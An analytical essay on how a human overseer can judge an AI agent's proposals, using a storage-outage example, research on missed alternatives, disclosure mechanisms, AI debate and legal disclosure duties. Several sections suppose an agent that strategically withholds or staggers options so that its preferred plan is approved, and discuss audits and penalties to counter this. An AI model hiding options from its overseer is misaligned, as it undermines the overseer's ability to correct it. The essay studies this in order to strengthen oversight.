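The bias can also favour the agent. In a session with automatic approval, which many Claude Code users choose, the agent's action goes ahead unless the overseer intervenes, so the action may feel like the status quo. Inaction by the agent and inaction by the overseer then lead to opposite results, and an explanation should make clear which of the two is the foil.

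### When another foil is needed

Comparing a proposal with what would realistically happen if the overseer refused it can be enough to justify refusing. If the proposal is worse by her weights, she should refuse it, whatever other options exist. If it is better, she knows only that approving beats refusing, which is enough to justify approving when she has no other choices, for example because there is no time to ask the agent for another plan.

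It may also be enough when refusing would do little harm. If the figures are right, an overseer who approves only proposals that beat refusing can't end up worse off than if she had refused. She can therefore lose at most the gap between refusing and the best option available. In the storage case, that gap is 53 − 16 = 37 if the colleague can restore the backup, but 150 − 16 = 134 if nobody would act. Even if she doesn't know the best option, she knows its total can't be below zero, so if refusing has a total of 5, she can't lose more than 5 points by overlooking it.

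When refusing would have serious downsides and there is time to consider other actions, the agent should add at least one of them as a second foil. Some laws require the same of public bodies that propose large projects. The agent also needs a second foil when its earlier actions have made the default worse. In that case, one of the comparisons should start from before those actions.

But a rule that only requires "another alternative" doesn't specify which one the agent should add. In the storage case, the engineer would refuse only if the agent added the read-only option.

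## When the overseer cannot think of the serious alternatives

An overseer who chooses the foil by asking a question can only pick an option she can think of. In the storage case, the engineer can ask about the backup and doing nothing, but not about running read-only.

Her confidence will probably rise with each answer, and up to a point it should. The chance that failing over is the best option overall is the product of two probabilities:

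P(best overall) = P(best of the options she knows) × P(no unknown option beats it, given that it is the best she knows)

Her questions can raise the first probability to 1, but they don't affect the second. Suppose she thinks failing over has a 50% chance of being the best option she knows, and that there is a 90% chance that no unknown option is better than the best one she knows. Two favourable answers then raise her confidence that failing over is the best option overall from 45% to 90%. If the second probability should have been 30%, her final confidence should have been 30%. The danger therefore depends on how well people judge what they have left out, which psychologists have measured.

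### How few options people think of

Much of the evidence comes from the University of Oklahoma, where Charles Gettys and colleagues studied how people think of possible actions. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises the experiments. In the first, students imagined that they sat on the committee dealing with the university's parking shortage and wrote down every action that came to mind, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers and collected ratings of how good each action was.

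The pool contained 25 actions that scored above 45, on a scale where the best action scored 100. The typical student listed about 11 actions, but only two or three were among the 25. The best action, improving the trolley and transit services, occurred to 7% of students. A high-rise car park, which scored 77.5 and was getting a lot of publicity in the student newspaper, was suggested by 63%.

Gettys suggests that people first recall what worked in similar situations, and analyse the problem more deeply only if nothing they recall seems feasible. This would explain why the engineer thinks of the backup, which would work, and stops there.

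Comparing two or three actions with 25 exaggerates the harm to someone who can choose only one. A student who thought of the high-rise car park had an action within 22.5 points of the best, however many others the student had missed. The students' overconfidence is more worrying. In a follow-up study, their median estimates of how many good actions they had missed ranged from 2.5 to 3, so they thought they had found about half of the good actions when they had found about a tenth. Gettys attributes this to people using the same memory search to list options and to judge how many are left, so they get no warning when it fails.

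Several obvious remedies did little. Students offered up to $1 extra for each good action scored about the same as those who weren't. Students who returned to the problem a week later mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas. Pairs who discussed the problem did no better than one person working alone, but combining the lists of two people who had worked separately did help. This suggests that an engineer who wants a colleague's ideas should ask for them before she describes her own or the agent's.

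Gettys's laboratory found the same pattern in five studies, but they used only two problems. The other problem was how to house a friend who had run out of money. Gettys reports that Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth found something similar in 1980, and he invited sceptics to test his conclusions with other tasks. The pooled list is also a conservative standard, since more participants would have added more options.

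The one clear exception comes from *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (1983), in which Engelmann and Gettys asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. They suggested an average of 26 distinct actions each. They also did well on the housing problem, where they had no special knowledge, covering an average of 5.0 of its six broad categories of action, compared with 3.2 for undergraduates. They scored about twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for many different uses of household objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore attribute the result to a general ability to produce varied ideas, and leave open whether expertise helps.

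Experience made little difference in the related task of listing possible explanations for a set of facts. Car mechanics thought of almost exactly as many possible faults as other people did. In another study, university advisers and students saw some of the courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The advisers' lists had a 51% chance of including the right major, compared with 48% for the students' lists and 91% for an ideal list. Years of looking after storage systems may therefore help the engineer think of alternatives less than one would hope.

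### Why the gaps are hard to notice

People can also miss gaps in a list that someone else has written. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with branches for systems such as the ignition and a final branch for all other problems. Some experienced mechanics saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of its main branches. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

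The mechanics were insensitive to the missing branches, and so were students. If the mechanics had allowed for the omissions, they would have moved those failures into "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that people don't transfer enough of the probability to this final branch. A main cause was that people underestimate possibilities that don't come readily to mind.

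An agent's menu can have the same effect. If the agent offers the engineer "fail over, restore the backup or do something else", she will probably underestimate how good "something else" could be. The parallel isn't exact, because the mechanics were judging how common faults were, not how good actions would be.

People even neglect alternatives that everyone knows about. In an experiment that Shane Frederick and colleagues published in 2009, 75% of participants said they would buy a DVD for $14.99. The share fell to 55% when the question included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases.

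Later research found a smaller effect. In *Opportunity cost neglect*, Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023) pooled 39 experiments, totaling 14,005 observations, and estimated a small effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the original experiments. They also found signs that studies with null or opposite results had gone unpublished, but these signs disappeared when they excluded the original experiments.

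The effect also appears in decisions that are more like oversight. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, asked 957 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on health priorities, to act as policymakers. A reminder that the money could go to other programmes made participants six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme.

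A company could easily add a similar reminder to every approval request, for example that the $15,000 could otherwise be spent on something else. This might make overseers slightly less ready to approve. But these experiments measured whether people turned an option down, not whether they then found a better one. The reminder could also make overseers refuse good proposals.

### How one comparison can hide others

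Asking about one alternative may make it harder to think of others. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (2020) gives the example of asking why Alex ate the cake. Someone who compares Alex with other people will look for differences between people, while someone who compares the cake with other food will look for differences between foods. The paper reports a study in which 340 adults looked for patterns that predicted an outcome and had to notice more than one kind of pattern to predict as accurately as possible. Those who committed to a particular contrast were worse at discovering the other patterns.

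Two of the Oklahoma experiments support the same conclusion. In one, participants guessed what an unknown place was from three clues: most people spend only a short time there, it has unusual smells, and it is open only during business hours. Participants who first considered whether it was a bakery tended to suggest other pleasant places, such as a flower shop, while those who first considered a dump were more likely to suggest places such as a chemical plant. The first suggestion had a weak influence when most people would have thought of it anyway, and a strong influence when it was unusual.

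In the other experiment, participants read about a young man who takes over a car dealership. They explained how it might succeed or fail because of either his personality or the economy. When they later wrote other possible futures for the business, they kept returning to the cause they had started with.

Participants in these studies did not have to think of actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about overseers. But they suggest that an engineer who asks about restoring the backup may next think of an older backup or a partial restore, rather than a different kind of remedy. The agent's answer could also narrow her thinking. If the agent stresses the hour of outage that failing over would save, she may look for something even faster and overlook options that are slightly slower but much cheaper.

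The experiment with the unknown place also suggests a remedy. Participants who managed to think of a place that fitted the clues "for another reason" showed almost no bias afterwards. An overseer could ask herself, or the agent, for an option that would work for a different reason from the ones already discussed.

### Asking for an option by its properties

An overseer can ask about an option without naming it by describing what she wants. Suppose the engineer asks, "Why not something costing under $5,000?" Three options in the table qualify, and an honest agent will compare its proposal with the one it ranks highest, the read-only option, which totals 61 by the agent's weights. She learns that the option exists and sees the comparison that would lead her to refuse.

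The result depends on which property she chooses:

| "Why not something that…" | Options that qualify | What an honest agent answers |
|---|---|---|
| costs under $5,000? | Backup, leave alone, read-only | Read-only |
| loses fewer records? | Read-only | Read-only |
| has a shorter outage? | None | No such option |

A $5,000 limit has an advantage over asking for the agent's second choice because it rules out near-copies of the proposal, such as the second duplicate site.

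Questions about properties can also cover every option she would prefer to the proposal, including ones she has never heard of. Suppose she judges options by adding up the things she wants to avoid, as in the table. Any option she prefers must then do better than the proposal on at least one of them, because otherwise its total couldn't be lower. So if she asks about outage, lost records and cost in turn, every such option will qualify for at least one of the three questions.

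The agent may mention only one of several options that qualify. Suppose the company could also fail over to a smaller site, which costs $12,000 and takes six minutes longer. The agent's total for it is 58, so if she asks only for something cheaper, the agent will name the smaller site instead of the read-only option. She can avoid this by asking for every option that qualifies or by setting a stricter limit, such as $5,000.

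#### Knowing which properties matter

To use this method, the overseer has to think of the right properties, and the parking studies suggest this is hard. Only 37% of students thought of any way to use the existing parking space more effectively, and only 23% thought of carpooling. When they judged how similar actions were, they seemed to group them by concrete strategies, such as building new facilities, rather than by general aims, such as reducing demand.

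In one experiment, students listed possible actions until they said they could think of nothing else. The researchers then gave some of them general hints, such as to find more parking without building more spaces, and gave others specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together. Students given general hints each added an average of 1.7 new categories of action, out of six possible, compared with 0.5 for those given examples. General descriptions therefore seem to be a better starting point than named options, at least when people search their own memories.

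Gettys's group also studied two skills that seem to help people think of hypotheses. One is noticing the attributes of a thing, such as that a coat hanger is long, thin and made of metal. The other is getting from those attributes to an idea, such as using the hanger to open a car door. The two skills were uncorrelated, and people above the median on both produced 67% more good hypotheses than people below it on both. When an overseer asks for an option by its properties, the agent takes over the task of getting from the properties to an option, but she still has to think of the properties.

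Before any emergency, a company could write a standard list of properties, including ones that are easy to forget, such as whether staff could reverse the action. The list would also keep the engineer from concentrating on whatever the agent's explanation had stressed. If she had asked only whether another option would shorten the outage, the agent would have accurately answered "no", and she might have felt surer about failing over.

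#### Searching honestly and understanding the answer

The agent also has to search honestly. Restoring the backup costs under $5,000, so an agent could stop at that option and still give a true answer. When the overseer asks about a property instead of a named option, the agent can choose the foil from everything that qualifies. She may learn of options she didn't know about, but she gives up some control over the comparison. That is a bad trade if the agent has a reason to withhold the best option.

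Finally, the overseer has to understand the answer well enough to judge it. The engineer may never have run the service read-only. She would need to know whether users can manage without saving changes, and whether the 1.5 hours of outage in the table includes the read-only period. If she can't find out in time, she may reasonably prefer an option whose drawbacks she already knows.

### Three kinds of ignorance

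An overseer may be unable to name an option because she has forgotten it, has never heard of it, or lacks the concepts to grasp it. Different questions help in each case.

**The engineer has forgotten the alternative.** Most of the experiments on missing options concern this problem. The students in the parking study could produce many of the missing ideas after a hint, and the mechanics presumably knew about the branches missing from their tree. Almost any reminder can help, including one that doesn't come from the agent. The engineer could ask what the company did the last time this happened, or consult a list of standard repairs.

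Recognising an option is also easier than recalling it. In the study of university advisers, a computer displayed subjects that other people had associated with the same courses, and participants could add them to their own lists. The chance that a list contained the right answer rose from 51% to 60% for the advisers and from 48% to 57% for the students. The improvement was modest partly because the computer's suggestions were incomplete. The suggestions alone would have done about as well as the participants who used them.

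In the storage case, the engineer has never heard of the read-only option. She can still ask the agent for an option with certain properties, or for the best option she hasn't mentioned. Once the agent describes the read-only option, she can understand it from a sentence or two and check parts of the description with a colleague. The experiments didn't directly measure this kind of ignorance, but people who overestimate how many of the familiar options they have covered are unlikely to be better judges of how many unfamiliar ones exist.

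**She lacks the concepts to grasp it.** Suppose the agent has devised a way to rebuild the damaged records from the undamaged ones, using mathematics that the engineer couldn't learn in one night. It would cause 1.5 hours of outage, lose no records and cost nothing. Its total is 60 by the agent's weights, so the agent would name it instead of the read-only option when she asked for something costing under $5,000. Its total by her weights is 15, the lowest of any option.

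She can compare the hours, records and dollars, but she can't tell whether the figures are right or foresee how the method might fail. Asking the agent to explain the mathematics would probably take time without changing this. More useful questions would be whether the method has worked on a copy of the data, whether staff could undo it, and what they would see early on if it was going wrong. A colleague could check the answers without understanding the method.

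She can also ask for the best option that she or a colleague can check. That would be the read-only option, with a total of 16, so she gives up only one point by insisting on something she understands. If the agent reported a much larger gap, she would have to decide how far to rely on figures she can't check herself.

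## Getting unknown alternatives put forward

An overseer who can't name an alternative needs someone else to mention it. The agent is often best placed to do so, but it may do worse by mentioning it. In the storage case, the engineer would choose to run read-only if she heard of that option. The agent slightly prefers failing over (57 points against 61), so if it cares only about its own totals, it does better by not telling her.

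Economists have studied the same problem with human experts, such as engineers who propose designs and civil servants who propose reforms. These economists ask what a decision maker can promise in advance so that the expert doesn't lose by disclosing an option.

### The investor and the broker

*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) gives the example of an investor who relies on a broker. The investor will sign a contract that determines which of three assets he holds. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable (state ω) or unfavourable (state ν). The investor has never thought about exchange rates, so he can only write a contract that names one asset for both states. The broker can tell the states apart and always prefers some assets to others, perhaps because they pay her more commission.

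| Asset | Investor's payoff in ω | Investor's payoff in ν | Broker's payoff in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| γ | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If the broker discloses nothing, the investor chooses β, which is worth 3 to him on average and 2 to her. If she tells him about exchange rates, he can hold α in ω and β in ν. That is worth (4 + 6)/2 = 5 to him but only (0 + 2)/2 = 1 to her, so she stays silent.

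Her silence is bad for both. A contract that holds γ in ω and β in ν would be worth 4 to him and 3 to her, which is better for each than β alone. But she has no reason to believe he would offer it once he knew enough to write the contract worth 5.

Piermont's solution is an iterated revelation mechanism, which works as follows:

1. The investor commits to a contract that he can already describe.
2. The broker discloses something new or declines to. If she declines, the standing contract takes effect.
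3. The investor proposes a new contract, which can use anything she has disclosed so far.
4. The broker accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, the standing contract takes effect. If she accepts, the new contract replaces it and they return to step 2.

In the example, the investor commits to β and the broker tells him about exchange rates. He would like the contract worth 5 to him, but she would reject it because β already gives her 2. Six of the nine possible contracts give her at least 2, so he chooses the best of these for himself, which is γ in ω and β in ν. Disclosure raises her payoff from 2 to 3 and his from 3 to 4.

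The March 2024 text of the paper gives a different answer, holding α in ω and γ in ν. With the paper's payoffs, that contract is worth 2 to each of them, so the investor would do better to keep β. This error doesn't affect the argument, because the contract worth 4 and 3 does what the example requires. The paper was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in 2025, according to Piermont's *Curriculum Vitae*.

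### Why the broker reveals slowly

The broker can gain more by choosing the order in which she discloses assets. Suppose the investor doesn't know about asset β either. He starts with α, which is worth 2 to him and nothing to her.

If she discloses everything at once, he proposes α in ω and β in ν, which is worth 5 to him and 1 to her. She accepts because 1 is better than nothing. But if she first mentions only that β exists, he switches to β, and her payoff rises to 2. When she then tells him about exchange rates, he has to offer her at least 2, so they end up with the contract worth 4 to him and 3 to her.

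The process therefore needs to allow as many rounds as the broker wants. If she could speak only once, she would mention β and keep quiet about exchange rates.

The investor could try to keep more for himself by starting with a contract she dislikes. In the original example, where he knows about all three assets, he could commit to α instead of β. After she disclosed the exchange rates, he could offer the contract worth 5 to him and 1 to her, and she would accept. But if she had nothing to disclose, he would be left with α, worth 2 to him, instead of β, worth 3. He gains on average only if the chance that she has something to disclose is above one half.

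The investor has little basis for estimating that chance, since it concerns things he has never thought of. Piermont shows that an investor who wants the best worst-case result should ignore future rounds. At each step, he should propose whatever is best for him now, as long as it leaves the broker no worse off than the standing contract. He can do this without guessing what she has left out.

### Why the promise is necessary

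Piermont's main theorem is that this kind of commitment is necessary and sufficient for full disclosure. The argument relies on the fact that an expert can always pretend to know less than she does, but can't describe an option she doesn't know. Any arrangement that relies on voluntary disclosure must therefore leave an expert who knows more at least as well off as one who knows less. Otherwise, the better-informed expert would pretend to know less.

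The theorem's other half is that the mechanism can produce any pattern of outcomes that meets this condition. After each disclosure, the decision maker proposes the outcome intended for an expert who knows only what has been disclosed so far. The expert's payoff never falls as she discloses more, so telling the decision maker everything is one of her best strategies.

Suppose an expert knows of an option that the decision maker doesn't, and it would help him while leaving her exactly as well off. She has no reason either to hide it or to mention it. To be sure of hearing about it, he has to make disclosure strictly better for her.

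The theorem also implies that a decision maker who can't make a credible promise can't guarantee full disclosure by an expert with different interests. In *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the decision maker is a politician who drafts environmental legislation with advice from a scientist. It seems unlikely that he could bind himself to let the scientist choose which draft becomes law. The promise is more plausible in business, where two parties can sign a contract and renegotiate it only if both agree.

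The mechanism assumes that new disclosures add to the decision maker's options without changing the value of those he already had, which may often be false in oversight. Piermont accepts that this excludes a new idea that "upends what he already understands". Suppose the storage agent tells the engineer about the replicas, and she realises from the description that the duplicate site has been copying the damaged records. Her committed plan to fail over would then be worth much less than she thought, but the mechanism would hold her to it unless the agent agreed to a change.

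It also assumes that the expert knows every option the decision maker knows. Engineers often know things that agents don't, and Piermont shows that a mechanism may then be unable to produce both full disclosure and an efficient choice. In his example, everyone knows of an option worth nothing to either side. The decision maker also knows of one worth 1 to him and 2 to the expert, and the expert knows of one worth 2 to him and 1 to her. If both disclose, someone has to pick between the two good options. Whoever gets 1 would have got 2 by hiding their own option, because the other would then have been the only good one available.

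### A veto for the storage agent

Suppose the engineer plans to restore the backup and doesn't yet know that the agent could fail over. She promises to keep her plan unless the agent agrees to a new one. If the agent described two alternatives at once, failing over and running read-only, she would propose running read-only. The agent would accept, since its total is 61 for running read-only and 101 for restoring the backup.

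The agent does better if it first mentions failing over. That plan beats the backup under both sets of weights, so it becomes the standing plan. The agent can later describe the read-only option and veto it. The engineer then knows that the option exists, but her promise prevents her from using it.

The engineer can still gain from the disclosure if some version of the new option is better than failing over for both her and the agent. Suppose a contractor could cut the outage under the read-only plan from 1.5 hours to 1.25 for another $4,000. The agent's total would be 50 + 5 = 55, slightly better than 57 for failing over. The engineer's total would be 12.5 + 5 = 17.5, much better than 27, so they would agree on this plan. The ordinary read-only plan totals 16 on her weights, so she would give up 1.5 points in exchange for learning about the read-only option.

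The loss is small here, but the veto conflicts with the overseer's purpose, which is to refuse or correct what the agent proposes. The mechanism works only if she gives up part of that power. If she keeps all of it, she will switch to the ordinary read-only plan as soon as she hears of it, and a self-interested agent can foresee this and stay silent. This conflict is an inference from Piermont's theorem, which concerns experts and decision makers in general.

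A company could try a narrower promise, in which the engineer keeps the right to stop everything but agrees not to replace the standing plan with a newly disclosed one unless the agent consents. In the storage case, she wouldn't be tempted to misuse the right to stop, because refusing and waiting for her colleague would lose her 53 points, compared with 27 for failing over. She could also refuse if she learned that the duplicate site was damaged. But without the agent's consent, she would still have to reject a new plan that was better than the standing one, and it is hard to see why a company would accept that.

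The problem shrinks as the agent's aims approach the overseer's. If the agent gave outages a somewhat lower weight, it would prefer the read-only option and propose it without any promise. An agent with slightly different weights might also disclose the option if its training had made it reliably honest about what it had considered. The theorem rules out a guarantee that rests on the agent's self-interest alone, but it doesn't imply that agents will stay silent. No such promise helps if the agent hasn't found the option.

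### Penalties for withholding

*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies a decision maker who announces in advance how she will choose from the options an expert reports. As in Piermont's model, the expert can hide options but can't invent them, and the decision maker can judge an option accurately once she sees it.

They begin with the case in which she knows what the expert is hiding but can't use it unless he reports it. Her best rule is to threaten that if he withholds anything, she will pick whichever of her own default options is worst for him. He can then hold out for no more than that option would give him.

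A company might create such a threat by auditing an agent's records. An expert's memory is private, but a reviewer may be able to inspect an agent's table of options before the agent acts. Suppose the engineer announces that if an audit finds a withheld option, she will restore the backup. The agent's total is 61 if it discloses the read-only option. If it hides the option and a fraction *q* of proposals are audited, its average total is

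57 + 44*q*

since an audit raises the total from 57 to 101. Disclosure is better for the agent whenever *q* is above 4/44, or about 9%. The engineer then gets the ordinary read-only plan and keeps her power to refuse.

She still has to keep her word. If an audit reveals the read-only option, she will want to use it, because it totals 16 on her weights, against 41 for the backup. But if the agent expects her to do that, its total after an audit is only 61, the same as if it had disclosed the option, so it loses nothing by trying to hide it. A penalty that doesn't damage the service, such as restricting what the agent may do in future, would be easier to carry out, but it would work only if the agent cared about the restriction. The audit also has to examine a record that the agent can't edit, and an agent built on a language model may have no complete table to inspect.

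When the decision maker doesn't know what the expert is hiding, Gan and Li find that disclosing more must never lower the expert's payoff, which is the condition in Piermont's theorem. To solve the problem, they assume that experts can be ranked so that each has all the options of a less capable expert and some others. The best rule then alternates between ranges where the decision maker does what she would do if she knew everything the expert could offer, and ranges where she keeps his payoff the same however much more he discloses.

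Unlike Piermont's investor, their decision maker knows which sets of options an expert might have and how likely each set is, so she can plan for all of them. An engineer who has never heard of running read-only can't write a rule about it, but the agent's designers might, because they know what kinds of tools they have given the agent.

Gan and Li also show that the decision maker does better when she has more default options, and that the expert can do worse. An engineer therefore has reason to keep a list of standard repairs that she can carry out without the agent. Even a repair she never uses could strengthen her position, because she could fall back on it.

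### What experts prefer to leave out

Without a promise or a penalty, whether an expert speaks up depends on how the new information makes him look. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) analyse a buyer who hires a contractor, for example to remodel her house. The contractor's costs may be high or low, and the buyer has not thought of every possible cost level. Before she offers him a choice of contracts, he can tell her about the levels she has missed.

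If she has overlooked only high costs, every contractor who has such costs will tell her, because otherwise none of her contracts would be worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor will tell her. Mentioning that a job could be done more cheaply would make every contractor look worse, and one who does have low costs can earn more under the contracts she would offer without knowing this.

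Contractors whose costs the buyer already knows to be possible may also want her to hear about higher ones. In a version with three cost levels, the two cheaper contractors both gain when she learns of the highest level, because they look better by comparison. With more than three levels, a cheaper contractor may not gain, because the buyer may start to expect high costs and stop offering a contract that suits it.

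The model concerns costs, not courses of action, but a similar bias could affect an agent that wants a large budget. It would have reason to tell its overseer about complications that make the job more expensive, but not about a cheap method she had overlooked. The storage agent might explain why duplicate sites are costly to run and leave out a repair that costs $1,000.

Experts may also disclose options selectively when the decision maker delegates by specifying which actions are allowed and letting the expert choose among them. Francetich and Schipper summarise a model from Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni's *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (2024), in which the expert reveals only extreme actions.

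A small example shows why this can help. Suppose an agent needs 20 servers on an ordinary night and 70 during a surge in traffic, but would always like 15 more than it needs. Only the agent, not its overseer, can see the traffic. The agent can run 20, 60 or 90 servers, and the overseer wants whichever number is closest to what it needs.

If she knows only about 20 and 90, she has to allow both. Forbidding 90 would leave the agent 50 servers short in a surge, while allowing it wastes only 20. If she also knew about 60, she would allow 20 and 60 and forbid 90, because 60 is only 10 short. The agent wants 85 servers in a surge and would rather have 90 than 60, so it tells her about 20 and 90 and leaves out 60.

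Francetich and Schipper report that in Lei and Zhao's (2021) model, decision makers delegate a larger set of projects when they are unaware of more contingencies. An overseer may therefore give an AI agent the most freedom on the tasks she knows least about, where she is also least able to notice what it has omitted.

The engineer can't be suspicious that the agent hasn't mentioned running read-only, because she doesn't know that the option exists. A seller whose car has passed an inspection will usually show the certificate, so a buyer can treat a missing certificate as a bad sign, but only if the buyer knows about inspections. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved a general version of this point in 2021, as Francetich and Schipper note. If a form required the agent to state the cheapest option it considered, the engineer could notice when the agent left that space blank.

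### A rival that names the foil

An overseer can avoid rewarding the agent for disclosure if someone else gains by disclosing. Piermont mentions work by Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt (2020), who use competition between sellers to reveal flaws that buyers don't know about in their own designs. Francetich and Schipper add that the method needs a neutral arbitrator and flaws that can be verified afterwards, although studies of real contracts find that the parties often disagree even then.

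With AI systems, a second agent could act as the competing seller. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two systems to argue against each other before a human judge, and rewarding the one that convinces the judge. In the storage case, one agent would defend failing over and the other would try to persuade the engineer to refuse.

The rival would choose the foil, and its interests would be opposed to those of an agent seeking approval. It would look for the option that, given the engineer's priorities, makes failing over look worst. Here that option is running read-only. The rival would gain by mentioning it even if she were still free to decide as she liked, so she wouldn't have to give anyone a veto.

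The engineer could challenge anything either agent said, and use one agent to test the other's claims. If the rival exaggerated the merits of running read-only, the first agent would have a reason to point out that users couldn't save their work. But if both agents left out the same option, she couldn't challenge the omission. Two copies of the same model might overlook the same options, and two agents with the goal of avoiding outages might each prefer not to mention a slower repair.

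Experiments on debate have mostly tested an ability other than putting forward unknown alternatives. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about the answers to questions on stories that the judges could not read. Language-model judges answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had been assigned an answer at random. On tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, results were mixed when debate was compared with judges answering alone.

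In both studies, the judge chose from answers that the researchers had supplied. The results suggest that a rival with information the overseer lacks can help her compare two known options. They don't measure how often a rival would propose a good option that nobody had mentioned, which is what the engineer needs from it.

### Doctors and reasonable alternatives

A legal duty to disclose alternatives applies whether or not the expert wants to disclose them, but someone has to decide which alternatives it covers. British courts have faced this question in cases about medical consent.

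The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk, partly because she thought that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured.

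The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks in a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Because the test depends on what matters to the patient, a doctor can't justify saying nothing merely by showing that other doctors would have done the same.

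*Montgomery* left it unclear who decides whether an alternative is reasonable. The Supreme Court settled this in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), which concerned a man who died of a heart condition in 2012. His widow and other relatives argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him. The cardiologist hadn't considered the drugs appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him.

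The court ruled that deciding which treatments are reasonable is a matter for professional judgement. A doctor may leave out a treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the view that it isn't reasonable. The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, four of which the doctor properly considers reasonable. She must tell the patient about all four, including the three she doesn't recommend, but she need not mention the other six. If having no treatment is reasonable, she must mention that too.

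The doctor therefore draws up the list, within limits the profession sets. A patient can complain that the doctor left out a reasonable treatment or failed to explain a material risk. To succeed over a missing treatment, the patient has to show that no responsible body of doctors would have left it out, or that the medical opinion for leaving it out has no logical basis. The patient must also show that hearing about the treatment would have changed the outcome.

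A similar duty would help the storage engineer if competent specialists generally regarded running read-only as a reasonable repair. The agent would then have to describe it, even though it preferred to fail over. But if a respectable group of specialists thought the option unsuitable, the agent could leave it out, whatever the engineer's own weights. The duty is also hard to apply to an agent that devises its own methods, because there may be no professional opinion about them. And the patients in these cases sued after they were harmed, whereas an overseer needs someone to check the list of options before she approves one.

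### Public objections to a government's list

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study alternatives before they take major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Since Congress amended it in 2023, the Act has called for "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. The agency must also analyse what would happen if it took no action.

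The government agency chooses the alternatives and also writes the statement of purpose, which gives it further influence. If the storage agent could define the purpose as "restore service within an hour", failing over would be the only repair that qualified. Courts have told agencies not to define a purpose so narrowly that only one option can achieve it, but agencies still have considerable freedom.

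Members of the public can comment on a draft and propose alternatives that the agency has missed, so an outsider can supply an option that the people affected have never heard of. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, the US Supreme Court held that people who want an agency to consider an alternative must explain it well enough for the agency to respond. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), a challenge to rules on Mexican lorries, it held that the objectors had lost the right to complain about missing alternatives because they hadn't named any in their comments. The court added that the agency remains primarily responsible for complying with the Act, and that some flaws may be so obvious that nobody needs to point them out.

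Two changes in 2025 gave agencies more control. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew its government-wide regulations on applying the Act, effective in April, leaving agencies to rely on the Act itself and their own procedures. In May, the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far to study environmental effects and feasible alternatives. Objectors can still argue that a list of alternatives is unreasonable, but they are now less likely to persuade a court to reject it.

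The engineer couldn't meet the objector's burden alone, because she would have to name the missing read-only option, and she doesn't know about it. A comment period would help her if it brought in a colleague or a second agent that did. At night, with the storage system failing, there may be time to consult only one or two others. For repairs it can anticipate, a company could invite objections to the agent's usual list of options well before anything breaks.
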